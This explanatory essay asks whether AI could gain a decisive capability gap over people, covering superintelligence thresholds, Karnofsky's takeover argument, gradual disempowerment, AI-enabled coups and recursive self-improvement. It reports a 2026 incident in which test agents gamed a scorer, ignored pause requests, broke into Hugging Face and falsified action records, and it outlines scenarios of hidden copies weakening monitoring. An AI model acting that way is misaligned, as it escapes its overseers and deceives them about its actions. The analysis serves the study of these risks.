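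The AI Futures Project uses a more quantitative definition. It counts an AI as superintelligent if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, the AI's lead over the best people is about twice the best people's lead over a typical professional. This definition has the advantage of measuring AI against a gap that people can already observe.

Chess shows how large such a lead would be. The best player in history reached a rating of 2,882. If a typical professional is rated about 2,500, a superintelligent chess player would need about 3,650. The best program of 2020 was rated 3,558, slightly short of that.

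We can do the same calculation for persuasion using the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Coached champion debaters moved people's views 2.8 points further than professional canvassers did, and AI moved them 4.1 points further than the debaters did. AI's lead over the debaters was therefore about one and a half times the debaters' lead over the canvassers. That is not far below the AI Futures Project's line, at least for short text conversations with no limit on how fast or how much the AI can write.

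Reaching the line at one task has not given AI control of anything. A system that reached it at nearly every task would be a much more formidable opponent, because it could combine persuasion with hacking, planning and science. But the line only defines superintelligence, so twice the gap may not be enough to overpower humanity, and a smaller lead may not be safe.

Grace gives the widest range. Its lower end, slightly more than one von Neumann, is probably too little to take over the world, and its upper end, a million present-day civilisations, is probably enough. If von Neumann counts as one person and a civilisation as 8 billion, the upper end is about 8 million billion times the lower one. Few people on either side of the debate would dispute these end points, and nearly all of the disagreement is about where between them the danger begins.

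Grace's range usefully counts the total thinking that AI systems do, rather than how clever a single system is. She adds that only part of this thinking would go towards gaining power for the AI, because some systems would have no goals of their own and most of the work would go into tasks that people had set. If AI did a tenth of the world's thinking and secretly spent 1 percent of its effort on gaining power, that effort would equal a thousandth of the world's thinking. This is much less than a tenth, but it might still be dangerous if few people were working on defence.

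### A threshold that moves

In a 2022 reply to Grace, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein accepted her argument that an AI only slightly more capable than people might do best by working within human society. But they said that if AI systems keep improving, one will eventually be capable enough to take over. This seems right if the rest of the world stays as it is. Grace's own upper end point implies that some level of ability is enough.

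One reader of their reply objected that the world will change as humanity learns to control AI better and gains other AI systems to help. The reader compared the argument to saying that one soldier should eventually be able to conquer the world, because a soldier with a sword could overcome only a few civilians and each new weapon since then has made a single soldier more powerful. No soldier can, because everyone else has the new weapons too. Even a military coup requires persuading many other soldiers to join, and coups often fail because people who are breaking their promises have trouble trusting each other.

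Grace also argues that what counts as human level depends on the tools people have. An AI that makes pictures would have been far faster than a human artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use an AI image generator. If people always have tools as capable as the most advanced independent AI, that AI may never gain an overwhelming lead over them at important tasks.

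She sees three advantages that an independent AI might keep over a person with a tool:

- There might be no equally capable tool, for example if training a powerful system always gives it goals of its own.
- An AI that carries out a whole project can fit every step to the final goal.
- Using an ability of one's own is quicker than operating a tool. This matters for small decisions in a hurry, but much less for a large decision that takes months, just as fetching a calculator hardly delays someone who is buying a house.

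The third advantage would matter more in a fast conflict such as a cyberattack, where a defender who stops to consult a tool may respond too late.

A small calculation shows when the moving threshold protects people. Suppose the ability of the best AI doubles every *T* months, and the defenders' AI is *L* months behind. The attacker's lead is then

2^(*L*/*T*)

If ability doubles every six months and defenders are a year behind, the attacker is four times as able as they are, and that ratio stays the same however advanced AI becomes. To be 1,000 times as able, the attacker would need to be about ten doublings, or five years, ahead. On this model, defenders are in danger when they fall behind or when AI suddenly speeds up, and the absolute level of ability matters much less.

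The main weakness of this defence is that the defenders' AI has to be on their side. In the discussion after the objection about soldiers, a supporter of the reply to Grace doubted that people would keep up without help, because AI is likely to improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it. Both sides agreed that much depends on whether people can use AI systems to keep other AI systems in check, and on whether the systems would cooperate against people.

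When an AI changes sides, the defenders lose its help and the attackers gain it. Suppose AI does 60 percent of the work of defence and a third of the AI defects. The defenders' strength falls from 100 to 80, and an opponent that had nothing now has 20. If all of the AI defects, the defenders have 40 and their opponent has 60. AI systems could be more likely than soldiers to defect together, because they might be copies of one model with the same hidden flaw in their goals. But they would still have to coordinate without anyone noticing, and defenders could make that harder by using systems from different developers and limiting how they communicate.

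## Could AI be dangerous without a large gap in intelligence?

AI could be dangerous without being cleverer than the cleverest people. A developer can run thousands of copies of one system, and people may hand power to AI or use it to seize power from others. The danger depends less on each copy's intelligence than on whether many copies would work together and what people let them control. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked another company's computers although nobody had told them to. This is the best evidence so far that copies can organise themselves. The harm was limited, and the agents ran on hardware that people could switch off.

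### Numbers, speed and copying

An AI that was only as able as a good employee would still have several advantages, including being able to work day and night. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so one copy of the AI running nonstop would work more than four times as many hours.

Copying also saves years of training. A thousand surgeons who each train for ten years need 10,000 years of study in total, but a developer can train an AI once and then run as many copies as the available hardware allows. Each copy has all the skills of the first, so a developer can duplicate even exceptional ability, which an employer can't do with a brilliant engineer.

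Faster thinking helps with work that extra workers cannot shorten. In a long proof, each step may depend on the one before, so a hundred mathematicians might finish no sooner than one. A mathematician who thought a hundred times as fast would do a hundred days' work in one day.

Copies of an AI can share what they find almost immediately, since one can save a file that thousands of others then read. But a large group is hard to organise. Ten copies form 45 pairs that might need to talk, while a thousand form 499,500. Adding copies also doesn't help with a problem that is too hard for every copy.

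### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky turned these advantages into an argument in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He sets aside why AI would turn against people and asks whether it could win if it did. By "defeat" he means that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Other writers had imagined an AI with abilities far beyond any person's, but Karnofsky thinks human-level ability would be enough:

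1. Somebody develops an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer.
2. The hardware that trained it can run several hundred million copies.
3. The copies earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have, until there are billions of them.
4. Since each has the skills of a well-paid scientist, programmer or trader, together they build an economy at least as large as the human one.
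5. If they then act together against people, humanity faces an opponent with similar skills and at least as many members.

The second step is a division:

copies × years = computation used in training / computation one copy uses in a year

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 317 million years), or roughly 300 million copies for a year. He compares that number of copies with 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Because the copies would never stop, they would work as many hours as about 1.4 billion full-time employees. If training took three months instead of a year, the hardware could run four times as many copies at once.

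Karnofsky's inputs, adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, describe a system that might arrive around 2036. Figures for an existing model give a much smaller number. Developers rarely publish these figures for their newest models, but Meta did for Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and needs roughly two operations per parameter to produce one token (a word or part of a word). The table uses an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second for each copy.

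| | Karnofsky's assumptions | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 10³⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Operations per second to run one copy | 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹³ |
| Copies that could run for a year | about 317 million | about 30,000 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from training, because Karnofsky assumed a training run about 26,000 times as large as Llama's. If a model took 100 times as much computation to train as Llama, but no more to run, there would be enough computation for about 3 million copies.

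Large developers also own more hardware than one training run uses. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of tests in July 2026. Tens of thousands of copies are therefore already normal, but hundreds of millions remain a forecast. No existing model can do every job that a person can do from a computer.

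Karnofsky doubts that people could stop AI systems by switching the servers off, because he thinks the systems would first look for somewhere safe to run. They might recruit people to rent servers for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing their normal work. Restricting AI to a few machines might not help either, because one escaped copy would then find plenty of spare hardware and little competition for it.

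Another reply is that rival companies and governments would all have AI, so none could dominate. Karnofsky answers that this balance fails if the AI systems side with each other against people. He expects some warning signs of this, but points out that human revolutions can break out quickly once people see a chance of success.

These answers depend on copies acting together, which Karnofsky assumes without argument. The 164 million people who qualify for Mensa have no common purpose, so ability and numbers are not enough to create one. His argument is incomplete without a reason to think AI systems would be different.

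### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's July 2026 tests of how well its models could break into software provided some evidence on this question. Each agent was supposed to work alone and had to get into one program through one particular flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs could not be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks.

METR found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to leave messages for each other on an internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

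According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets the company hosts. Hugging Face later found that the only customer content the agents reached was solutions to test problems, according to the security firm Elastic. The agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

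The agents' coordination was more remarkable than the damage. One agent became the main organiser and, while active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the message board. Others took on specialised jobs, set up mailboxes and agreed on signals for claiming or vetoing work. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the rest. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent soon joined the attack. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

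The agents shared a goal because they had nearly the same problem. Most were stuck, and a general way to fool the program that scored the tests would have helped all of them. About 95 percent were copies of a single research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that their habit of contacting each other came from earlier training in which the company had let agents cooperate.

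The group was far from perfectly organised. Agents ignored requests to pause and interfered with each other's work. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Some refused to take part because the attack was unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent had doubts about running unauthorised code but dropped them when one of the others posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

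The copies had found a way to work out the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they also shared a mistaken belief that the scoring program would check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about it. OpenAI says their efforts did not improve their scores.

Because copies of an AI share mistakes, a crowd of them is less useful than a crowd of people. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of judging a question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If 101 copies have the same 60 percent chance but always reach the same answer, the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time. The copies can still divide up work, but they are poor at checking each other.

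METR's account has limits. Its team spent only six days at OpenAI and used AI to read most of the records, which were too long for people to read. METR warns that the AI summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. The agents were also unusually good at hacking, so the incident does not show what a crowd with ordinary skills could do. OpenAI was also running the tests without its usual safeguards. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack computer systems by a factor of more than 100.

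Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* in a personal capacity. She compared the incident with the simpler cheating that researchers had seen six months before, and felt the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. That group could bring in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gain control as staff handed over more of their work. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same systems.

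This is a judgement about a trend, and most of the steps Cotra describes have not happened. In July the agents were trying to pass a test, and they hid things to fool a scoring program. A hidden group would have to deceive people for months, including people looking for it. Cotra argues that the agents could have tried much harder to hide if they had been trying to fool people.

Defenders can use numbers and speed too. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the days it would normally have needed. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company had to use a model it could run on its own machines.

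### Handing over power gradually

AI might also gain power without attacking anyone, if people keep giving it the work on which their own influence depends. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a series of small improvements in AI could wear away human influence over the main systems of society, and that this could end in an existential catastrophe. In their scenario, ordinary incentives would be enough to cause this, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI.

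Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, and companies need them to work. People can therefore put pressure on both by striking, resigning or refusing to serve. Suppose taxes on wages bring in half of a government's revenue and taxes on AI companies bring in a twentieth. A general strike would be a disaster for that government. If the shares were reversed, it could ignore the strikers but would have to listen to the AI companies.

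Each step in handing decisions to AI could look sensible at the time. A company that has a person approve every decision may be slower and more expensive than a rival that leaves decisions to AI, so even managers who dislike the trend have a reason to follow it.

On this route, AI only needs to be about as good as the people it replaces, or somewhat worse and much cheaper. But it has to reach that level in most of the jobs that give people influence, so an AI that was brilliant at mathematics and poor at everything else would replace few of the people in those jobs.

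*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while human influence declines. Slow change gives voters, courts and unions time to object, and their objections could interrupt the progress. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people could prevent the decline in their influence, but think it would take international coordination, extensive regulation and new research. If people wait to object until governments no longer need their work or their taxes, they will have lost much of their power to insist on a change.

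### A small group with AI

People could also use AI to take power from everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examined this danger in 2025 and summarise their work in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup using AI, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

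They assume more capable AI than Karnofsky or Kulveit do. This AI surpasses the best human experts in the skills most useful for seizing power, such as developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. It could still be ordinary at other things, and it would not need its own goals, because the plotters would supply the purpose, money and legal authority.

Davidson and his colleagues name three sources of risk. A leader could replace staff with AI that is loyal only to that leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI that other people then rely on. Or a few people could have AI with dangerous abilities that nobody else can use.

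The first of these matters because coups normally need many people to cooperate. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of going along with it. The chance that all of them do is

0.9²⁰ = 0.12

If obedient AI replaces 15 of the officers, the chance rises to

0.9⁵ = 0.59

Real officers watch what the others do, so their choices are not independent. But a plotter who needs fewer people has fewer who might refuse or warn someone.

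### Which barriers hold?

Several barriers limit AI's power today, but most of them depend on human choices. AI systems cannot vote, hold office or own property in their own name, and the money they earn goes to their owners. So Grace is right, for now, that an AI's work may enrich other people without giving the AI any power.

The law is less of an obstacle to an AI that is willing to break it or has people to help. The agents in July tried to open accounts with Hugging Face, and OpenAI has seen no sign that they succeeded. They got in using other people's accounts. Karnofsky expects human allies could own property and sign contracts for an AI, and that some people would knowingly do business with one.

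Legislators could also give AI systems legal rights. Karnofsky accepts that AI systems may deserve rights and would like to find a compromise that respects them. A right to own property would remove one of the main barriers, though it might also give AI systems something to lose in a conflict with people.

None of this protects the public from AI's owners. If a few companies receive most of the income from AI, the rule that AI cannot own anything makes those companies richer and more powerful. Preventing a small group from seizing control requires limits on what people may do with AI, such as outside checks for secret loyalties in AI systems and rules against giving one leader sole command of them.

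Distrust protects people only if they act on it. In late May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but they advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Two weeks later agents in a new round of tests were inside Hugging Face's systems. The staff had the authority to stop the agents and enough information to be suspicious, but they did not see how serious the problem was.

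Copies of the same model share mistakes, which will limit what any group made up mostly of that model can do, even without laws or vigilance. A group of different models would share fewer mistakes, so it would be less limited. Shared mistakes are also unreliable protection because copies that share a mistake may also share a harmful goal.

People were able to stop the agents once they tried. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until 19 July, and between those dates the agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That monitoring depends on accurate records of what agents do, and about 7 percent of the agents whose records METR examined had falsified records of some of their actions,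 though so far only in small tests.

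## Would AI that improves AI widen the gap?

AI that improves AI widens the gap between AI and unaided people, as all progress in AI does. Whether it would also put one developer far ahead of its rivals depends mainly on whether each advance makes the next one come sooner. AI already helps a great deal with AI research. Outside investigators think this help is the main reason Anthropic, which develops Claude, was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. Available estimates, which are very uncertain, suggest that the help is still too weak to keep progress accelerating without more people and hardware.

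### From one machine to the next

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. He imagined a machine that surpassed every person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion."

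In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that this reasoning requires gains in intelligence to bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligence. If each machine can design a successor 10 percent better than itself, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as good as the first machine. If each improvement is instead half the size of the one before, so that 10 percent is followed by 5 and then 2.5, the machines keep improving but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first.

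Chollet thinks real loops behave more like the series that stalls. Robots already help build better robots, and rich people invest their money to become richer, yet neither process has exploded. When one part of a system improves, Chollet argues, the other parts become bottlenecks. His main example is science, which constantly produces better tools for doing science, yet in his view physicists achieved about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000.

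In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky argues that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which he says is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in the year 1200. He adds that feedback loops differ enormously in speed, and that a nuclear chain reaction is one too. He broadly accepts Chollet's description of recent science but blames human bureaucracies for what Chollet describes.

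The growth of the world economy shows that bottlenecks need not stop a feedback loop. But people kept it growing by adding workers, machines and researchers, so it is poor evidence about a loop that has to run on its own output. Chollet's point about physics shows that progress got harder, but it doesn't rule out that many more researchers could make up for the added difficulty.

### A model of the loop

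Economists have a simple model that puts these two effects together. Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to train an AI to a given level. When *A* doubles, a developer can train an equally good model with half the computing power. The model assumes that

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *L* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only about 52 percent, because researchers duplicate each other's work and compete for the same computers. The exponent β describes how quickly good ideas run out. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29 percent unless effort increases.

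While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as developers can hire. If AI does it, better algorithms also produce more research from the same hardware, so *L* rises with *A*. In the simplest case the two rise in proportion, and the formula becomes

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β (λ/β above 1), continues at a steady rate if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes three months.

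| λ | β | λ/β | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 months | 22 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 7.6 months | 50 months |

Ten doublings make training about 1,000 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training became 700 times as efficient between 2019 and 2026, measured by the cost of matching GPT-2, a 2019 language model. That is nearly ten doublings in seven years. Even in the bottom row, where progress keeps slowing, AI researchers would complete slightly more than that in about four years. So automating research could make progress much faster for a while even without setting off an explosion, provided that the first doubling really came that quickly.

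In the top row, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 45 months. That is impossible, so some limit would end the acceleration, but the model doesn't show whether this would happen after five doublings or fifty.

### What past research suggests about λ/β

If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, dividing the logarithm of efficiency's yearly growth factor by the logarithm of effort's gives an estimate of λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues have collected estimates of both growth factors. For efficiency, they range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The lowest covers only small models and only the first and largest stage of training, for which another estimate is threefold. The highest covers the whole process of building a model. For effort, the estimates are that the number of staff at leading developers grew two-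 to threefold a year, and the number of AI chips grew 3.3-fold.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold (like staff) | 1.2 |
| 3-fold | 3.3-fold (like chips) | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 3.3-fold (like chips) | 1.9 |

The answer can be above or below 1, depending on which reasonable figures one uses. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) say they think the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and produce extremely fast progress even without additional chips.

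By contrast, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. But in the model above, progress can still accelerate when ideas get harder to find (β greater than zero), as long as λ is larger than β.

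A value of λ/β above 1 is also not quite enough. In the simple model, each 1 percent gain in efficiency raises research effort by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and multiply λ/β by two further numbers, one for how much a model's capabilities improve with better algorithms and one for how much a more capable model adds to research. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency added only half a percent to research effort, λ/β would have to be above 2.

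### Computing power and training time

All these estimates come from years in which developers added people and chips at the same time. An AI that took over the research might multiply the effort a thousandfold while the number of chips hardly changed, and AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and the rest for final training runs. With a thousand times as many researchers and no new chips, each could run a thousandth as many experiments.

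How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. A good researcher rules out many bad ideas without testing them, and can learn more from a small test than a poor researcher does from a large one. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers and computing power substitute for each other in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

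In his 2017 reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast but had ordinary computers. He expected a speed-up of five at most from giving ordinary researchers computers a thousand times as fast. A 50-fold gain from a thousandfold increase in effort corresponds to a λ of about 0.57, close to the value in the table. But most experiments in 2017 were far smaller than they are now.

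If some experiments are indispensable, λ falls towards zero as research effort outgrows the supply of chips, whether it starts at 0.57 or another value. An acceleration that had begun would then fade.

Training time could also slow progress, because building a new model from scratch takes months. Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient algorithms also shorten training runs and experiments. This is true, but a developer that uses an efficiency gain to shorten training has less of it left to improve the model. An eightfold gain could produce an equally good model in an eighth of the time, or a better model in the usual time, as if the developer had eight times as many chips.

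A more capable AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model. They expect it to work more slowly than the software loop, because somebody has to build the chips and the power supply.

### Does more efficient training mean a larger gap in ability?

A thousandfold gain in efficiency would let a developer train a model as though they had a thousand times as many chips, but nobody knows how much better that model would be at negotiating or planning a campaign. The gain would only double ability if ability rose with the tenth root of efficiency, but would multiply it by about 32 if it rose with the square root. No one has measured this relationship for the skills that bring power, and most of those skills have no agreed unit.

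The answer probably also differs between skills. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore improve very fast at programming, mathematics and algorithm design, where a computer can check results quickly, but improve much less at work where nobody can tell for months whether a decision was right.

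The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* defends a stronger version of this view. It argues that no system can get good at solving a kind of problem without a source of such problems, and that most kinds come only from slow contact with the real world. If so, a system that improved itself inside a data centre would become a superb AI researcher but not a superb politician. Cunningham and colleagues think progress in narrow skills could eventually improve other skills too.

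Even if AI sped up progress only in skills where a computer can check the result, that could affect who would win a conflict, because hacking is one of those skills. AI's lead in hacking might grow quickly while its lead in diplomacy hardly changed.

AI may also be much better at some parts of AI research than at others, which would produce a spurt of progress rather than a lasting acceleration. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them free. Efficiency doubles, then stops improving until somebody works on the other process. Some parts can also be improved only so far. If a program already runs at half a chip's theoretical speed, the best possible programmer can only double the program's speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's AI agents to orchard robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit.

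### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Most of the figures about AI's part in AI research come from the companies that sell it. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, lists two of them. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with people supervising only the general direction, up from 1 percent in March. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. In September OpenAI reported that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic has also reported that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company released a preview of its programming tool.

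AI's share of the work is a poor measure of how much it speeds up progress. If writing code takes a fifth of a researcher's time, an AI that writes all of it instantly makes the researcher only 25 percent faster. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI tools made them a median of three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR suspects that even the estimates of value may be too high.

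Anthropic has set itself a warning threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. In its public report of August 2026, it said AI helped substantially but not enough to double its pace. Anthropic was less confident in the version it kept private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

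Alongside that review, METR published the best outside evidence so far, based on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The table gives METR's estimates as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

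| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (could be near 1.3 or 3) |
| Scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do.

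METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted so long. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier, industry-wide acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress. It attributes this to a research breakthrough, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

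There are good reasons to be cautious about METR's estimate. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The evidence for acceleration also depends on unreleased models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the released models alone could still support the argument that there was a single jump and no change in the trend.

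Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and let it use their models for free, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

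Anthropic employees gave a much higher figure for their own productivity. Those who used the company's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they were right, and the gain worked like a twelvefold increase in research effort, a λ of 0.6 would make progress about 4.4 times as fast, more than double METR's estimate. METR regards the employees' answers as very weak evidence because they were quick responses to informal polls. But some of the difference may be real, because people who finish their own work 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same chips.

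### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Progress can double in speed without starting an explosion. Anthropic was also adding computing power while its models improved faster, and people still directed most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. METR's estimate can't show whether Anthropic's acceleration would continue under those conditions.

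In a rough calculation from September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Since AI coding agents appeared, the figure has been about 9 percent. Over ten points, 9 percent compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity and 15 percent to a fourfold gain. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the effect of better AI on research productivity would have to be a little over one and a half times as strong as it has been.

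The 9 percent figure relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. If engineers overrate that help, as the polls at Anthropic suggest they may, the true figure is lower. But Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the return has been rising, so an average over the whole period may be out of date. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

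In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam puts the shortfall much higher. He calculates that the loop would need to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. He argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research so far, that each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up than the last, and that the chips and money required keep increasing. He also argued in September that there was no sign of faster progress. METR's report, published two months later, is evidence against the last claim but does little to weaken the other three.

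In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam adds that running more copies of an AI is a poor substitute for a better one. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents gets problems solved faster, but it soon stops helping them solve harder ones. If he is right, a developer could not make up for weak AI researchers by running millions of them. He admits there have been few such experiments.

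Patel expects a stronger loop because AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went very quickly from useless to extraordinary. He thinks both fields contain many easy gains for anyone with enough persistence and knowledge. The orchard comparison fits this view too, and the disagreement is largely about how many easy gains there are. But testing many ideas about AI takes an expensive experiment, whereas mathematicians can check a proof without a data centre.

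Some of the people closest to the work take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously but don't predict one. In a paper that InfoCom describes, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and other researchers warn that automated research might compress years of progress into months or less. They calculate that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models. They accept that shortages of hardware, work that resists automation, or diminishing returns could prevent this speedup. Those who work for AI companies signed in a personal capacity. They know more than outsiders about what their systems can do, but their employers benefit when people believe the systems are powerful.

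METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion after changing its mind several times during the investigation. Some forecasters still reacted strongly. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. For that, the loop would have to grow stronger very soon and improve a much wider range of skills than the easily checked ones METR measured.

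### Three different gaps

"The gap" between AI and people can mean several things, and faster AI research affects each of them differently.

The gap between AI and unaided people grows whenever AI improves, because people's brains stay the same. It would keep growing even if AI played no part in improving AI. Faster improvement by AI would only make AI reach a given lead sooner, leaving people less time to prepare.

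The gap between AI and people who have AI tools depends on how far those tools lag behind that AI. By the earlier calculation, the same delay leaves defenders further behind when AI improves faster. If their AI is six months behind an attacker's and efficiency doubles every six months, the attacker has a twofold lead. The lead would be fourfold if efficiency doubled every three months, and 64-fold if it doubled every month.

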